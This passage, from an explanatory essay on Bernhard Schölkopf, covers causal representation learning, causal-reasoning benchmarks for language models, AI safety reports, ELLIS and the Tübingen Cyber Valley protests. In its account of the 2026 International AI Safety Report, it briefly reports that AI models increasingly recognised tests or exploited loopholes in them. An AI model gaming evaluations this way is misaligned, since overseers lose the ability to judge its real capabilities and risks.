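Then u₁ and u₂ are independent and have exactly the same distribution as z₁ and z₂. If z₁ is the daylight and z₂ the cow's position, u₁ and u₂ describe every picture equally well, with a different g to match. But a change in the daylight alone changes both u₁ and u₂. No algorithm given only pictures can determine which description is right, however many pictures it gets. The theorem shows that such a mixture exists for any two or more independent hidden variables with a probability density, normal or not.

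The theorem still allows a method to work if its built-in biases happen to suit real images. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with 50 random starting points for each setting. The starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some of the models were good, but the researchers found no way to identify them without knowing the true variables. They also found no sign that disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn a later task, which had been one of the main reasons for wanting them.

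### What paired views and interventions add

One response is to show the algorithm two versions of each picture. Many image systems already learn this way. Engineers crop a photograph or alter its colours, and train a network to give both versions a similar representation. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues divided the hidden variables into content, which stays the same in both versions, and style, which may change. They proved that, under suitable conditions, this training recovers the content and discards the style. However, it recovers the content only as a block, so it doesn't separate the cow's position from its size. The engineers also decide what counts as style when they choose which alterations to make. If they vary the brightness, the network may discard information about the daylight,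 even if a later task needs it.

Interventions can reveal more about the hidden variables. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) considers two hidden variables and three data sets. One data set comes from the undisturbed system, and each of the others comes from an intervention that sets one variable independently of its causes. The algorithm is told which data set is the undisturbed one, but not which variable each intervention changed. The paper proves that any model of the assumed kind that fits all three data sets has the right variables and the right causal arrow, up to relabelling and rescaling.

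The proof compares data sets. In the farmyard, it uses the ratio of a given picture's frequency in winter to its frequency in summer. The camera and the lamp's sensor work the same way in both seasons, so their effects cancel and the ratio depends only on the daylight. If the ratio always rises or always falls as the yard gets darker, it reveals the daylight up to a change of scale. The lamp's brightness can then be recovered in the same way if someone sets it at random.

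For the result to hold, the function g must be smooth, invertible and free of noise, and the original and altered mechanisms must not happen to match in a special way. With more than two variables, the theorem needs two different interventions on each one, and researchers must know which data sets belong together. The scale of the variables remains unknown, so researchers can't use the result to predict the exact outcome of a new intervention, although it does preserve the strength of each causal influence. Von Kügelgen and colleagues checked the two-variable theorem on artificial data with only two measurements per observation. The model with the correct structure usually fitted best, and it was the only one that recovered the variables.

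### A test on a real optical system

Researchers had mostly tested such methods on artificial data that met each method's own assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a real device, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end and a camera at the other. The light passes through two rotating polarisers, filters that dim it depending on the angle between them. The five hidden variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the two polariser angles. The experimenters set all five, so they knew the right answers. An ordinary network trained with those answers could read all five from the images, so the task is solvable in principle.

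They tried one method from each of three families, and none reliably achieved its goal:

- *Contrastive learning from interventions*, a method that Schölkopf co-authored, scored 0.29 for recovering the variables, where 1 is perfect. On simulated images without noise it scored 0.89.
- *Multiview learning*, which looks for what different measurements have in common, recovered the light's colours from the camera and the light sensors. It failed on the polariser angles, although one of its inputs was an almost direct reading of the angle.
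- *CITRIS*, which uses sequences over time and is told which variable changed at each step, scored 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data, again out of 1.

The large gap for the contrastive method suggests noise was its main problem, since its theory assumes the same hidden variables always produce the same image. The failures of the other two are harder to explain, because they did about as badly in the simulation. A simple mistake is unlikely, because Gamella and colleagues had reproduced the original artificial experiments, searched widely for good settings and consulted some of the methods' developers. But they tested only one method per family and favoured those with public code.

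I take this as strong evidence that the theorems had not yet produced dependable tools by early 2025, but not as evidence that the theorems are wrong. The tunnel is far simpler than a farmyard, so a method that fails there will probably fail on harder problems too. Gamella and colleagues think the field has put too much effort into weakening the theorems' assumptions and too little into making the methods work.

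### Do language models need causal training?

In 2019 Schölkopf wrote that machine learning was bad at generalising from one problem to the next. Large language models are a serious challenge to that diagnosis. They learn to predict text, with no explicit causal model, yet they handle many tasks that nobody trained them for specifically.

In 2023 Zhijing Jin, Schölkopf and others published two tests of whether language models can reason about causes. The first, CLadder, has 10,112 questions on three levels. *CRAwDAD* (2025) illustrates the levels with an example about coffee and exams. At the lowest level, the question is whether students who drink coffee get better marks. At the next, it is whether making students drink coffee would improve their marks. At the highest, it is whether a particular student who drank coffee would have done worse without it.

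Questions at the first two levels can have opposite answers. Suppose half the students are well prepared, and 90% of the prepared students drink coffee but only 10% of the others do. Suppose also that coffee lowers the pass rate from 90% to 80% for prepared students and from 40% to 30% for unprepared ones. Coffee drinkers then pass more often than the rest, 75% against 45%, because most of them are prepared. But making everyone drink coffee would give a pass rate of 55%, and banning it would give 65%.

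*RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes how a program generates each CLadder question from a causal graph and computes the correct answer. Some versions replace the variables with invented words, as in "zory affects gwet", so that a model can't rely on background knowledge. In the second test, Corr2Cause, a model is told which variables are correlated and must judge whether a causal claim follows. The models of the time did little better than guessing. Training on such questions helped, but not after the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions, which is the kind of failure Schölkopf's diagnosis predicts.

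*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the CLadder findings as systematic errors on interventions and on questions about what would have happened otherwise. A CLadder question supplies all the necessary information, so a model only has to choose a formula and calculate. Language models have become far better at this since 2023, which makes the early errors a poor guide to current models. The same paper points out that these tests leave out judging whether the evidence allows a causal conclusion at all, which people often need to do in practice.

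On one reading of the progress, scale supplies enough causal knowledge. Text contains many reports of experiments, from which a model can learn the results of interventions it never carried out and the methods for analysing new ones. On the other reading, the models repeat causal facts that people have written down. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes causal knowledge from causal reasoning, because a model can answer an everyday question correctly from patterns in language alone. Questions that use invented words help to separate the two, but a model may also have learned the standard forms of such puzzles.

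I find the first reading more convincing for problems that people have already put into words, but less so for the problem that causal representation learning set out to solve. Image models learn what a cow or a lamp is from captions, which are a form of supervision, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to these models. A biologist looking for unknown causes in measurements of cells has no captions for them and may still need data from interventions.

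## What have Schölkopf and the institute said about AI, society and Europe?

Schölkopf has written far less about society than about methods. In a few newspaper essays, interviews and speeches, he has mostly argued that AI is a change on the scale of steam power and electricity, and that Europe should therefore do more of the basic research itself.

### The comparison with steam and electricity

Schölkopf's first essay for a general audience appeared in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in January 2015. He and his co-authors discussed some implications of "big data", which had made machine learning popular with people hoping to make money from it. Schölkopf says on his homepage that the newspaper put some text above their names that they had neither written nor approved.

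Schölkopf presented a broader thesis at a New York University symposium on the future of AI in January 2016. He argued that the first two industrial revolutions were about generating energy, converting it and using it on an industrial scale, and that the current one is about doing the same with information. *Die kybernetische Revolution* (Schölkopf, 2018), published in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* on 15 March 2018, starts from this thesis and recommends ways for Europe to keep up. He assumes that other people share the thesis. When he received the Körber Prize in September 2019, he said, "We are in the middle of the third industrial revolution" (DW, *German AI professor wins top science prize*, 2019).

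Schölkopf gave a fuller version in his BBVA prize *Acceptance speech* (2021). He dated the start of the information revolution to the mid-20th century, when the field was called cybernetics, and divided it into phases. In the first, people prepared symbols for computers and wrote the programs that manipulated them. In the second, machine learning finds patterns in raw data such as photographs. A third, causal phase "may be starting". This account makes his own research the next phase, but the poor results of causal representation learning on real images so far give that view little support.

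He also said in the speech that the new revolution might affect people differently from the earlier ones. He argued that our ability to process information makes us human, not our physical strength, so machines that process information affect us in subtler ways than machines that process energy. His examples were systems that diagnose diseases, manipulate information, influence elections and help build weapons that make decisions without being accountable.

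The comparison suggests how large the change might be, but not how to respond to it. In the open letter that launched ELLIS, the signatories drew a hopeful lesson from it. They argued that European democracies and values had managed the social changes of the first two industrial revolutions, and that European values should help shape this one too. That is a generous account of the first revolution, since Britain industrialised long before most of its adults could vote.

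### Superintelligence and chatbots

When Times Higher Education asked Schölkopf in October 2019 which predictions about AI were hype, he said that everything related to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was hype "at this point" (*Interview with Bernhard Schölkopf*, 2019). He again argued that trained systems transfer poorly to related problems, so it was naive to extrapolate from successes such as object recognition and translation.

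The remark is best read as a judgement on the systems of 2019, because he did not say that superintelligence was impossible and he pointed to a weakness that progress could remove. Language models have since removed a good part of it.

His next widely available comments on the subject came in 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, in *Don't chase after the Americans*, an interview with the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. He called it "absolutely fascinating" how well such systems worked and described them as a distillation of what humanity has written down. But he said that because chatting with them feels almost like chatting with a person, people are tempted to credit them with properties they lack. He saw a danger that people would conclude that the problem of intelligence is solved and that we understand how it works.

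Thinking that the problem of intelligence is solved is a separate mistake from thinking that we understand how intelligence works. Better models are evidence on whether the problem is solved, but they don't show that anyone understands intelligence, since engineers can train a system successfully without knowing why it succeeds. Progress in AI has therefore weakened the warning about understanding less than the warning about the problem being solved.

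Schölkopf made few statements of his own about AI and society in 2025 and 2026. On 1 June 2026 he sat on a panel about Europe's AI economy with Cem Özdemir, the head of Baden-Württemberg's government, according to the programme in TECH Europe's *Bernhard Schölkopf*. His published comment on a new laboratory in May 2026 was about research. He took part in the public debate in those two years mainly as an adviser to two international bodies, whose conclusions aren't necessarily his own.

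### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain asked for a regular review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, chairs the review. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, but a team of just over 30 wrote it.

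Schölkopf was a senior adviser for the International AI Safety Report 2026, as he had been for the 2025 edition. The senior advisers reviewed a consolidated draft, and the writers decided which of their comments to adopt. Maksym Andriushchenko, who studies AI safety and alignment at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, had a larger role. He was one of three chapter leads and oversaw the sections on what AI can do now and what it may be able to do later, according to the ELLIS Institute's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

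In those sections the writers described AI abilities as "jagged". Leading systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still made mistakes when counting objects in a picture or recovering from simple errors in a long task. Coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Much of the gain came from refining models after initial training and letting them compute for longer before answering. The writers considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at the same rate, or accelerate sharply if AI began to speed up AI research.

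On safety, they reported that testing models before release had become harder, because models more often recognised tests or exploited loopholes in them. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans, most of them voluntary, for managing the risks of their most capable models. The writers made no policy recommendations, and a disclaimer says the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual adviser or writer.

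### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and later elected its members, including Schölkopf, from more than 2,600 applicants. The United Nations (2026) states that members serve in their personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's announcement, *Scientific Director Bernhard Schölkopf Joins UN Global AI Panel* (2026), is therefore misleading in describing him as "representing Germany".

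The confusion is understandable, because the official list in the United Nations' *Panel Members* gives a country under each name. But it lists two people under Germany, Schölkopf and Maximilian Nickel, a research director at the American company Meta. The selection criteria did include geographical balance and due consideration of governments' nominations, as well as expertise, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

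The panel published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on governing AI. One of its main findings is that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. The panel warned that current safeguards can't keep pace. It also said that governments need evidence to act well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. A fuller report is due in 2027.

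Bengio and Clare had described nearly the same problem in February as an "evidence dilemma". Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and Schölkopf and the Brazilian computer scientist Teresa Ludermir also worked on both projects. The two reports' agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

Some of the strongest statements at the launch came from individuals. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said the risks to societies, security and the human species were too high. It would be wrong to attribute either statement to Schölkopf or to infer that he has withdrawn his 2019 remark. His membership shows little more than that he thinks the assessment is worth doing.

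### The case for a European laboratory

Schölkopf was among the researchers behind the ELLIS open letter of 24 April 2018, published less than six weeks after his essay in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Almost 200 people signed it. The letter starts from the premise that machine learning is at the heart of a technological and social revolution and that Europe is not keeping up. According to the letter, many of the best laboratories and places to take a doctorate were in North America, and investment there and in China was far higher than in Europe. ELLIS (2018) keeps the text online with later additions.

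The third part of the argument was that companies were doing a growing share of basic research and offering high salaries and a good deal of freedom, so universities were losing the people who would teach the next generation. Most of the companies doing the best research were under American or Chinese control. Science|Business reported European Commission estimates that private investment in AI in 2016 was between 2.4 and 3.2 billion euros in Europe, almost 10 billion in Asia and 18 billion in the United States.

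Yet the signatories wrote that AI research had plenty of funding, but that outstanding researchers were extremely hard to attract and that only such people attract others. Europe had only a few posts good enough to compete for them, such as Max Planck directorships and full professorships at ETH Zurich.

The signatories proposed ELLIS, an organisation run jointly by several governments and modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. It would have laboratories at the strongest sites, permanent posts, and a career path from junior researcher to full professor. Each laboratory would grow to at least the size of a major Max Planck institute, with about 100 million euros for infrastructure and an annual budget rising to 30 million euros within ten years. Researchers could divide their time between ELLIS and a company, and ELLIS would take only a modest share in the start-ups they founded.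 The signatories wanted this to begin in 2018.

A rival proposal, CLAIRE (since renamed CAIRNE), appeared that June. The researchers behind it wanted a central facility and investment across all areas of AI. The two groups agreed to endorse each other, but the ELLIS signatories insisted on concentrating on learning, which they considered the best chance of approaching "human-level general intelligence". This was a bolder prospect than Schölkopf's comments on hype a year later would suggest, although human-level intelligence is not superintelligence.

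### What came of the letter

ELLIS began in 2018 as a professional association. Its founders announced it on 6 December at a machine-learning conference in Montreal. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Top European Machine Learning Scientists Join Forces to Establish European Excellence Network* (2018) lists plans for a research network, a European doctoral programme and links with industry. ELLIS had no public funding yet, and the scientists expected companies to sponsor a few fellowships and doctoral posts at first.

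The network and the doctoral programme now exist, so the letter succeeded in organising researchers, but it did not produce the inter-governmental laboratory it called for. The first institute, in Tübingen, did not open until five years after the letter, and its money came mainly from private sources instead of several governments. The Hector Foundation's 100 million euros equals the sum the signatories wanted for the infrastructure of one laboratory. Spent over ten years, it would provide 10 million a year, a third of the annual budget in the letter, in addition to whatever the state of Baden-Württemberg contributes.

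ELLIS was meant to reduce dependence on America, but the companies that supported it at its founding included Amazon, Facebook, Google and NVIDIA as well as Bosch, Porsche and Siemens. Schölkopf told Science|Business that the competition was not a zero-sum game. He said European universities could not hide their good students from American companies, so it was better if those companies opened laboratories in Europe, where researchers could push them towards more open research. He would have preferred the London company DeepMind to stay independent of Google, but he was glad that it had at least stayed in Europe.

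In his 2021 speech, Schölkopf added a reason that has less to do with jobs. He argued that people build technology to serve purposes that depend on culture and ethics, so Europeans must help invent these systems if they do not want to become "mere consumers" of systems built on values they may not share. But where a system is invented doesn't settle whose values it will serve, particularly if an American company employs the inventors.

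### Research without large computers

By 2023 the cost of training language models had made the problem worse. In the Leopoldina interview Schölkopf saw three options for European researchers:

- train a model from scratch, for which neither a university nor even a Max Planck institute has the computing power
- take an existing model and fine-tune it for particular problems
- use OpenAI's or Google's models through their interfaces

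Public institutes cannot manage the first on their own, and the other two leave them dependent on whoever trained the model. Schölkopf did not choose between them. He said that Europeans should not just chase the Americans but make sure that innovation also happens in Europe, and he pointed to the mix of universities, industrial laboratories and start-ups in Cyber Valley. ELLIS could add something that America does not offer in the same way, such as doctoral students with supervisors in two countries.

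On 20 May 2026, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and Kyutai, a non-profit AI laboratory in Paris, gave a more specific answer by launching KE:SAI (Kyutai ELLIS Scalable Autonomous Intelligence), which has offices in both cities. Andreas Geiger, a professor in Tübingen, is its chief executive, and Schölkopf is one of five co-founders. Its researchers will work on *physical AI*, meaning systems that act in the real world, and on *world models*, which predict how a scene will develop (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *Kyutai and ELLIS Tübingen launch KE:SAI*, 2026).

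They want to find compact representations of the world, so that a robot can learn in simulation with less data and computing power. That would reduce the need for expensive trials with real machines. The first goal is a complete set of self-driving software that anyone can use and that matches the best. Schölkopf said that KE:SAI would turn fundamental questions in machine learning into "scalable, open-source breakthroughs in world modeling".

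The plan avoids direct competition over language models and focuses on a field with large European customers, the car and machine makers. It also suits Schölkopf's long-standing interest in models that can predict the results of an action. It is unclear whether a small laboratory can match the self-driving companies, which have large fleets collecting data. The money is not wholly European. Kyutai provides the initial funding, and its original backers were the French companies iliad and CMA CGM and the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt.

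### Amazon and the protests in Tübingen

The policy of working with American companies met its strongest opposition at home. In October 2017 Amazon announced it would join Cyber Valley. According to the Max Planck Society's *Amazon wants to join Cyber Valley*, the company promised 1.25 million euros for research groups, the same amount as the other industrial partners. It would also pay 420,000 euros a year for the work of doctoral students and postdocs at MPI-IS, and open a research centre with 100 jobs next to the institute.

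Schölkopf and his fellow director Michael Black were to support the centre as "distinguished Amazon scholars" while continuing to run their departments. Amazon had just bought Body Labs, a New York company that Black had co-founded. Schölkopf kept his part-time post until 2023. He defended the funding, saying it improved the training of young researchers, whom both science and industry needed.

On 6 July 2018 a loose alliance called NoCyberValley held its first rally, "Against the sell-out of the city, the university and the knowledge", according to Berliner Gazette's *NoCyberValley*. The Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), a Tübingen association that opposes militarisation, published the critics' most detailed text the same day. In that text, *Das Cyber Valley in Tübingen und die Transformation zum Rüstungsstandort*, Marischka (2018) objected that state and industry were jointly funding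 nine research groups and several professorships, and so intervening deeply in what universities study and teach.

Amazon's direct payments to the institute were fairly small. The 420,000 euros is about 1.4% of the 30 million euros a year that the ELLIS signatories associated with a major Max Planck institute. The directors' second jobs are more serious, because a Max Planck director decides what a whole department studies. DFG-VK (2021), a German pacifist organisation, complained that both Tübingen directors were paid by the state and Amazon at the same time. A director with a permanent post can safely refuse a company's wishes, but he may still come to favour questions that interest the company, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

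Cooperation grew despite the protests, and Amazon and the Max Planck Society later set up a "Science Hub" in Tübingen for research on causality, computer vision and machine learning. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Amazon and Max Planck Society establish Science Hub* lists Amazon's contribution as nearly 700,000 euros in the first of five planned years, under an agreement that also regulates intellectual property.

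The other objection was about weapons. Marischka pointed out that ZF Friedrichshafen, a Cyber Valley partner, has a long history as an arms supplier. He also noted that Airbus's defence division supported a start-up centre in nearby Reutlingen. That centre was not part of Cyber Valley, so this evidence is indirect. He added that researchers in Tübingen had worked on autonomous landing, route planning and swarm behaviour for drones. He conceded that their motives were probably scientific and commercial, but thought that armed forces would be the first to use the results.

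Ralf Herbrich, then head of machine learning at Amazon and earlier Schölkopf's co-author on the representer theorem, told a local newspaper that Cyber Valley's members did not support military uses of AI. Marischka called this dishonest given ZF's membership, and said the promise was practically worthless because nobody could enforce it. The protesters demanded that the University of Tübingen's "civil clause", which commits the university to peaceful research, bind all of Cyber Valley.

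IMI (2020) recounts that a local writer asked Cyber Valley's spokespeople whether anyone could misuse the research for military purposes, and they replied that they had no such projects. Their reply didn't address the critics' worry, which was about what others would do with published results. The same writer had defended basic research by comparing it to a bread knife, which remains a bread knife even if someone uses it to kill. That comparison does address the worry, but it would excuse almost any research.

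Schölkopf is more definite on his homepage, where he writes that he does no military research and that nobody should use AI for "aggressive military purposes". He also links to open letters against autonomous weapons and against a military project at KAIST, a South Korean university. The word "aggressive" does not rule out defensive uses, and his personal commitment does not bind other departments or partner companies.

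Critics also attacked the argument about Europe. FIfF (2018), an association of computer professionals concerned with peace, noted that an MPI-IS spokeswoman had justified the research by saying, in a newspaper's paraphrase, that its development should not be left to the Americans and Chinese. Marischka argues that such reasoning cuts off debate about what the research is for, because people can answer any objection by saying that somebody else will do it anyway. The ELLIS signatories also argued that European values should shape the technology, but they did not say who would decide what those values require. The protesters in Tübingen wanted a say in that decision.
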